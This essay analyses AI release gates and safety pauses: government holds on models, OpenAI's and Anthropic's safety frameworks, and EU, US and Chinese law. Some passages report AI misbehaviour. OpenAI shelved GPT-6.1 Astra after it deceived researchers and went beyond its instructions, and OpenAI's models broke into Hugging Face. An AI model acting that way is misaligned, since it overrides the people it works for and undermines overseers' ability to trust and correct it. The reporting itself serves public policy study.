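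The sum is accurate only if followers keep advancing at the same speed during the hold and the hold delays release by its full length. The leader loses less if its followers depend on distillation, or if the government's tests run alongside the company's own.

Rivals with closed models can be much closer behind than open-weight developers. OpenAI's planned launch was only 17 days after Anthropic's. If the two models were about equally good, an 18-day hold on Anthropic alone would have erased its lead. A short hold therefore has little effect on a country's lead over open-weight developers, but it can eliminate a company's lead over rivals that are exempt.

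Reviewing every model doesn't necessarily make the loss grow. If each release comes 30 days late but the developer keeps working at full speed, it stays 30 days behind its old schedule. The loss does grow if a hold slows work on the next model, as the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could have done if it had lasted.

Finally, the sum uses the hold's actual length, which was known only in hindsight. On 12 June nobody outside the government knew whether the models would be gone for a weekend or a year, so customers had to plan for the longer absence. A review with a 30-day limit could do less damage than an 18-day shutdown with no set end date.

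### A framework that few can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration decided not to publish the framework, although the June order had classified the hacking tests but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

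The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from the left and the right was demanding its release, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The secrecy favours big companies, which know what the government will ask for. It may also weaken the review, because developers that don't know the rules may not volunteer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found that people in the industry already feared this.

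The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework amount to licensing without a law. After what happened to Anthropic, companies know what may follow if they refuse a polite request. Officials could also abuse this power in secret, for instance by approving one company's model while delaying a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election.

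The administration responds that developers take part voluntarily and decide for themselves when to release. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic, so fear can't be the only reason it cooperated. But OpenAI called the limited preview a departure from its plans, and it released the model widely only after the government had finished testing.

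A better defence of the government is that it needs some way to act quickly. Legislation takes months or years, and a dangerous jailbreak might cause harm sooner. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. So the critics object mainly to how the government used this power, and several bills in Congress would set rules for it.

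The R Street Institute's more basic objection is that export controls work only where officials can control a physical bottleneck, such as a shipment of chips. But a closed model also has a bottleneck, because users reach it through its developer's service, and one letter stopped Fable 5 worldwide within hours. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the August framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Exempting open-weight models made some sense in August, when the best of them were still far behind at hacking, and no American review could have stopped Moonshot from publishing its weights anyway. But the exemption also applies to American developers, who could avoid the review by publishing their weights, the only kind of release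 that nobody can undo.

The framework's limit to "state-of-the-art" models creates a second gap. As the frontier advances, a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 will no longer qualify, even if it is just as dangerous as Mythos 5 was in June. The government would then review a capability when it first appears in a closed model, but not when it becomes available to everyone. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Lutnick shut down Mythos 5, and the framework did not apply to them.

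## Company safety frameworks and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The government's holds in June slowed both leading American developers at nearly the same time. A company that voluntarily holds back a model lacks that protection, because its rivals can keep selling theirs.

OpenAI first delayed a model's release over safety concerns in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but published only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the bigger versions one at a time, ending with the largest in November. In August, two recent Brown University graduates put online a model of the same size, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The gate therefore lasted almost nine months but kept a model of this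 size from the public for only about six. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, so the early copy apparently did little harm.

### How a safety framework works as a gate

OpenAI judged GPT-2 as an individual case. Companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do about them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

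A framework has four working parts. OpenAI used all of them on its Astra model in the summer of 2026.

1. **A capability threshold.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.
2. **A test.** On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that its latest evaluations no longer let it rule out the Critical level for Astra. After more tests it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.
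3. **A required safeguard.** A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical one also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.
4. **A decision.** A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The people who decide whether to release a model also run the business, so a release gate works only if they are willing to lose time and money. OpenAI's leaders were willing to do so in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that. The reasons were Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

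OpenAI reported that securing the computers it uses to train and test models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Four days before OpenAI described its pause, its closest rival, Anthropic, said that its own most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and it remained among the leading developers after slowing down alone for a few weeks.

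### What the frameworks say about rivals

A company might be less patient if a careless rival were about to overtake it, and the frameworks allow for this. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause can't loosen legal requirements, which OpenAI covers separately in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

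Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. It does give the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's rules. But without the clause, OpenAI might rewrite the framework when a rival pulled ahead, having made no promise to announce the change or to limit how far the safeguards could fall.

OpenAI could argue that Moonshot met the condition in November 2026 by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. But OpenAI was tightening its own requirements at the time.

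The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader exception. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. This exception could apply earlier than OpenAI's, which takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise of the three. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Under an exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk.

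In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic has kept part of its old release gate. It plans to keep its protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do. But its commitments to delay a model depend on the competition and cover only "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that were developed, with help from AI-driven research, at twice the previous pace of progress.

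| Anthropic's position when it has such a model | Is it committed to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one can contain catastrophic risk | Yes, until its own precautions are as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind, with weak or unknown precautions | No |

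The last row describes what people usually mean by a race, and it may also be the most common situation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies this close together will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but this is a statement of intent, and the company can still decide either way.

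Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped and the others didn't, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support, since in it a moderate rule that binds only the leader lets a less careful follower win. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

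In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz also reports the worry that other companies will see no reason to make a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

The critics have the stronger argument about trust. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to act on it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with a trust that appoints some of the board's members, but no outsider can veto the changes. The company has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

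Still, the new commitments have one advantage over the old ones. Anthropic promises to match precautions that all its relevant competitors have taken, so rivals get something in return for being careful. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models, though, this conditional restraint works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

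### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

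The High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do. Jain complained about how GPT-6.1 tended to behave, so the model probably failed a newer requirement. In August OpenAI had said that it wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The decision is harder for outsiders to check than one based on a published threshold, because "the bar" depended partly on the company's own judgement.

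OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months beyond the planned date for a new Astra model. AISI puts the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, so a two-month delay would use up 29% to 50% of the lead. The real loss was probably smaller, because GPT-6.2 was more than a late release of GPT-6.1 and OpenAI could keep working on it while GPT-6.1 was shelved.

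OpenAI also had other new models to sell in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra was a few weeks old, and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news broke. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2 by November. If OpenAI lost customers that autumn, it would be hard to tell how many left because it hadn't released GPT-6.1 and how many preferred a rival's new model.

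The delay was part of a wider slowdown. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It now also tests alignment and monitors behaviour when its own staff use a model. Such checks can delay a company more than a release gate does, because they also slow the research it would otherwise continue in private.

### Whether GPT-6.1 was worth selling

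A sceptic would say that OpenAI gave up very little by withholding a defective product, as any sensible manufacturer would. The main attraction of GPT-6.1 was that it could work for long periods without help, and few businesses would give a model unsupervised access to their files and accounts if it deceived people and overstepped its instructions. Releasing it would have brought OpenAI complaints and perhaps lawsuits. Tsoy's model predicts that competition rewards care in such cases.

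Concern for sales probably explains much of the decision to shelve the model, but I doubt it explains all of it. OpenAI said the model narrowly missed the bar. A company that cared only about sales could have launched it as a preview with a warning, or restricted which apps it could use. Software companies often sell flawed products and fix them later. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected stock market listing, which gave it reasons both to keep its releases on schedule and to avoid a scandal.

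A harder test would be a model that works well for its buyers and is dangerous mainly to other people. Anthropic faced something closer to this when it restricted Mythos Preview, since many customers would have paid for a model with such hacking ability. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is weak evidence of what it would do with such a model, especially if a rival were already selling something similar.

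It is also only one case, and it became public because a newspaper learned of it. Outsiders seldom hear about models that a company quietly drops or releases after a narrow failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, made a related complaint a few weeks earlier. He welcomed that summer's temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

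### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment work, and it might extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after dozens of earlier transfers.

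Anthropic can't use a model in its own research before training it, so this six-week delay threatens its technological lead as well as its sales. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over a rival, and between 20% and 34% of a lead of 4 to 7 months over open-weight developers.

In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but in November it chose to slow down. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its rules, then tightened them. What the two companies had written about rivals was a poor guide to what they did in 2026. This is somewhat encouraging, but either company is still free to speed up again next year.

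Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. One morning's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks proves little, and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend. Still, the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

Amodei thinks caution can even help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes instructing new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then become much more interested in the practices, according to Amodei, who calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

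Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field and that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. That concession weakens the argument that a careful company must stay in the lead to do any good, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

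Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The suggested wait under the rules that Amodei wants lawmakers to adopt is perhaps 60 to 90 days. By that measure, Anthropic will accept alone about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

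## Laws on model release in the EU, the United States and China

Amodei wants laws that would make every developer wait longer to release models than Anthropic is willing to wait alone. A law can do this only within its jurisdiction, so a government that regulates strictly has to consider whether developers will comply or avoid its market and release their models elsewhere.

### Two predictions about strict rules

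In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's power to set standards for the rest of the world. A company that sells in Europe has to meet European rules. If one version of a product is cheaper to make than two, the company will sell the European version everywhere, even where the law is laxer. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rules, so that its local competitors bear the same cost.

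The opposite prediction is that governments will loosen their rules to compete for companies, and that companies will push them to do so. American states competed this way for company registrations, and Delaware attracted many of them with laws that managers liked. AI companies warn that a country with strict rules will get new models late, or that its own developers will fall behind.

The correct prediction depends on the rule. Let *D* be the cost of treating the strict market separately, and *L* what the company would lose elsewhere by following the strict rule everywhere. The company follows the rule worldwide if *L* is less than *D*, and only in the strict market if *L* is greater. It leaves that market if the smaller of *D* and *L*, plus the cost of obeying the rule there, exceeds what it earns there.

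For a safety test, *L* is small, because a company that has tested a model for Europe has already paid for the test. *L* is larger for a waiting period. Suppose Europe accounts for a fifth of a company's sales and requires a 30-day wait. The company would lose 30 days of the new model's worldwide sales by waiting everywhere, but only the equivalent of 6 days by waiting just in Europe, and it could easily block European users for a month. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for rules about how to test a model and weak for rules about when to release it.

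### What the EU requires of a new model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document each new model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from those duties.

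- **Before release**, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any serious risks and protect the weights from theft.
- **After release**, it must keep managing those risks and report serious incidents.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with EU law. Those that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety report before releasing a model, but they can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

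The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao (高, 2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating a model, ordering changes and having a model taken off the market. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

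The EU can block a model, but it allows release by default. The power to order a model's withdrawal may be enough for a closed model, but for open weights such an order comes too late. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading weights to a public repository as putting a model on the European market, so the AI Act can reach a company like Moonshot. But the Commission could do little more than fine Moonshot and order it to stop distributing copies.

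Enforcement also depends on staffing. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

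The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025, and the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That part mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
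| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

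The amendments even gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for more, a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had made a similar complaint in a 2024 report on the European economy. Another reason for delay was practical, as the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules weren't ready.

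The result partly fits the prediction that governments loosen their rules to compete. The postponed rules would have affected thousands of European businesses, while the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese. A government probably finds it easier to keep a strict rule when foreign companies bear most of the cost. But developers of general-purpose models also had a finished code of practice to follow, while the standards for the postponed rules were missing, which could also explain why the two sets of rules were treated differently.

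### Whether developers kept models out of Europe

Several companies have released AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and to EU users in July. The delay was ten months for Anthropic's chatbot Claude (July 2023 to May 2024) and almost three for OpenAI's video generator Sora (December 2024 to February 2025). In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming models that could process images from the EU, blaming the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. When it released them, the licence for the weights excluded companies based in the EU.

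These cases are weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which didn't apply to new models until August 2025. Google's delay and Meta's dispute were mainly about data protection. The cases support the prediction about timing, because each company treated Europe separately instead of holding back its product worldwide. All but Meta entered the market within a year, which suggests that Europe is too valuable to abandon. Meta's licence kept law-abiding companies in Europe from using its models, but anyone there could still download a copy.

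By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether they will keep models off the EU market. In June, European users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days because of a US government order.

### Three American bills

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest proposals for frontier model laws in American states failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

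*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that parts of the Californian law then reappeared almost word for word in a federal proposal. So rules do spread, but those that have spread so far place little burden on developers.

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft federal bill, on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. In July the two representatives followed it with a bill covering only frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In October Politico published a third text, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. None of the three had become law by early December.

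| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private auditors with a government licence | Private evaluators with a government licence | Private evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | No clear power to block | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
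| Standard for blocking | None | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Much the same figures, for a foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Deadlines | Audit and transparency rules expire after three years | Evaluators report at least every six months; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
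| State laws | Suspends laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, with no end date | Overrides the same kinds of law and bars states from suspending a model |

Under Anthropic's draft, developers pay the evaluators, but the payment can't depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports Bullock's argument that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This competition would weaken the rules, as competition between governments can. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the industry, and the government must revoke its licence if it approves inadequate safeguards. But only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have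 to hire one.

The Great American AI Act is weakest on what happens after an audit finds problems. Bullock notes that a developer could hire an auditor, give it access to records and then perhaps ignore its advice. Auditors would have to refer cases of imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but the draft grants no clear power to stop the model.

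The FRONTIER Act has such a power, which works in four steps.

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary judgement that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request and has to prove its case.
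3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer can challenge a final order in court.

An order can also stop training or internal use, so it can do more than a release gate. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The bill would make these orders the only lawful way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose.

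Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Hashim reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

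Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended court approval as a protection against abuse and compared it to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

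Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, having lost two models because of one letter. But a developer can still sell a wrongly blocked model a few weeks later, while a block is useless once the weights are out. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by allowing the block first and a challenge afterwards, though until there is a final order a developer can go to court only on constitutional grounds.

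The bills' treatment of state law matters because the states have acted faster than Congress. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written because it would suspend so many state laws. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress shouldn't override state law without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its October draft seemed to abandon that position. Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In December, Amodei conceded that the override had been too broad and said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, according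 to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

### Tests that cannot block and orders that lapse

A test that can't block a release has an effect only if people act on the result. Customers may avoid the model, or a court may later hold its developer liable. The developer can weigh these risks against what it would lose by releasing late, and may decide to take them if a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race predicts this choice.

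Timing weakens such a test further. An evaluator under the FRONTIER Act must report at least every six months, but a developer doesn't need a report before releasing a model. Open-weight models match closed ones in hacking after 4 to 7 months, so one could match a newly released closed model before the next routine report. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a report within seven days if an evaluator decides that its earlier approval no longer holds.

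An order that expires also gives the developer a reason to wait. Suppose the order costs a company *r* a day and lapses after *T* days, and the repair that would satisfy the government costs *F*. If the company expects no further order, it makes the repair only if *F* is less than *rT*. At $10 million a day, it would spend up to $450 million on the repair to avoid a 45-day order, while an order with no end date sets no such limit. To keep the model off the market after the deadline, the government has to find the staff and evidence to act again.

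There are good reasons to accept this weakness, since customers can plan around a known end date and officials can't quietly keep a company's model off the market for years. The FRONTIER Act's renewable orders seem a fair compromise. A provisional order and one final order can together last 135 days, which is longer than the shortest estimate of open-weight models' lag in hacking. A government that used the full period could therefore erase an American developer's lead over open-weight rivals.

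### What a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations catches

A law needs to define which models it covers before anyone has tested them. Training compute is a convenient criterion because developers can estimate it before training starts, while they can measure dangerous abilities only once they have a model. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

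| Model | Training compute | Above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, by Epoch AI's estimate | Yes | Yes |

The American threshold also excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Anthropic's figures on its training compute are right. The commerce secretary couldn't use the bill's emergency orders to stop a model below the threshold, however dangerous it was.

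Followers are even more likely to stay below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If the leader used exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then at the yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a follower 4 months behind can match its model with 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and one 7 months behind with 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. After about 15 months, the same capability takes less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold too. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers the first model with a dangerous capability but no longer applies to new models that match it by the time the capability is becoming widely available.

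Distillation makes this worse, because the follower benefits from the teacher model's training without having to count the compute used for it. The EU does count compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little to the total. If a teacher uses a trillion parameters for every token, generating a million answers of 2,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is 0.04% of the EU's threshold.

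The EU can lower its compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, and it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities justify this. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from an overzealous regulator, but the threshold would need to fall to keep covering the same capability. A better rule would use compute to decide which models need testing first, and cover smaller models if their test results warrant it.

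### China's registration of public AI services

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before opening the service to people in mainland China. Officials check the company's application and test the model. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

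A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that the company has to test for, including discrimination, violations of privacy or copyright, and political content that the government forbids. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions. On a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every question about politics.

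China's release gate is stricter in form than the European and American ones, because a service can't open to the public until the authorities approve it. This can cause long delays. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later.

China's registration rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, which doesn't include publishing weights. A Chinese business that builds a public chatbot on those weights has to register it, but a developer can upload the weights to Hugging Face for the rest of the world without passing the registration assessment. The assessment also isn't designed to measure whether a model can attack a company network on its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so whatever checks Moonshot had to pass in China didn't remove that danger.

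The claim that America's rivals have no release gates is therefore wrong in general, but right for hacking and biological weapons. A strict American gate on those abilities would have no counterpart in Chinese law, especially for open weights. However, China already has an agency that can hold back public AI services, and its developers are used to applying to it, so China could add tests for hacking or biology without building a new system.

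China's experience also counts against the idea that any strict gate makes a country lose the race. Chinese developers went from years behind to months behind while this gate was in force. It probably didn't slow them much because it didn't restrict research, open weights or sales to foreign customers. They also faced little competition at home from companies outside the gate, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. A government can keep a strict rule more easily if it also keeps out companies that don't follow it, but few democracies would want to control their internet as China does.

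On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If those standards applied when a developer publishes weights, they would close the biggest gap in China's release gate but also restrict the open models that have won Chinese companies users around the world.

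## The White House Accord and proposals to slow down together

No national law binds every developer that matters, and a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. The obvious remedy is for all the leading developers to accept the same limits at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse but doesn't think the companies should police themselves. A common slowdown suits whichever company is ahead when it starts, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

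Later that month the companies did sign a common document, but it put no limit on their speed.

### What the six companies signed

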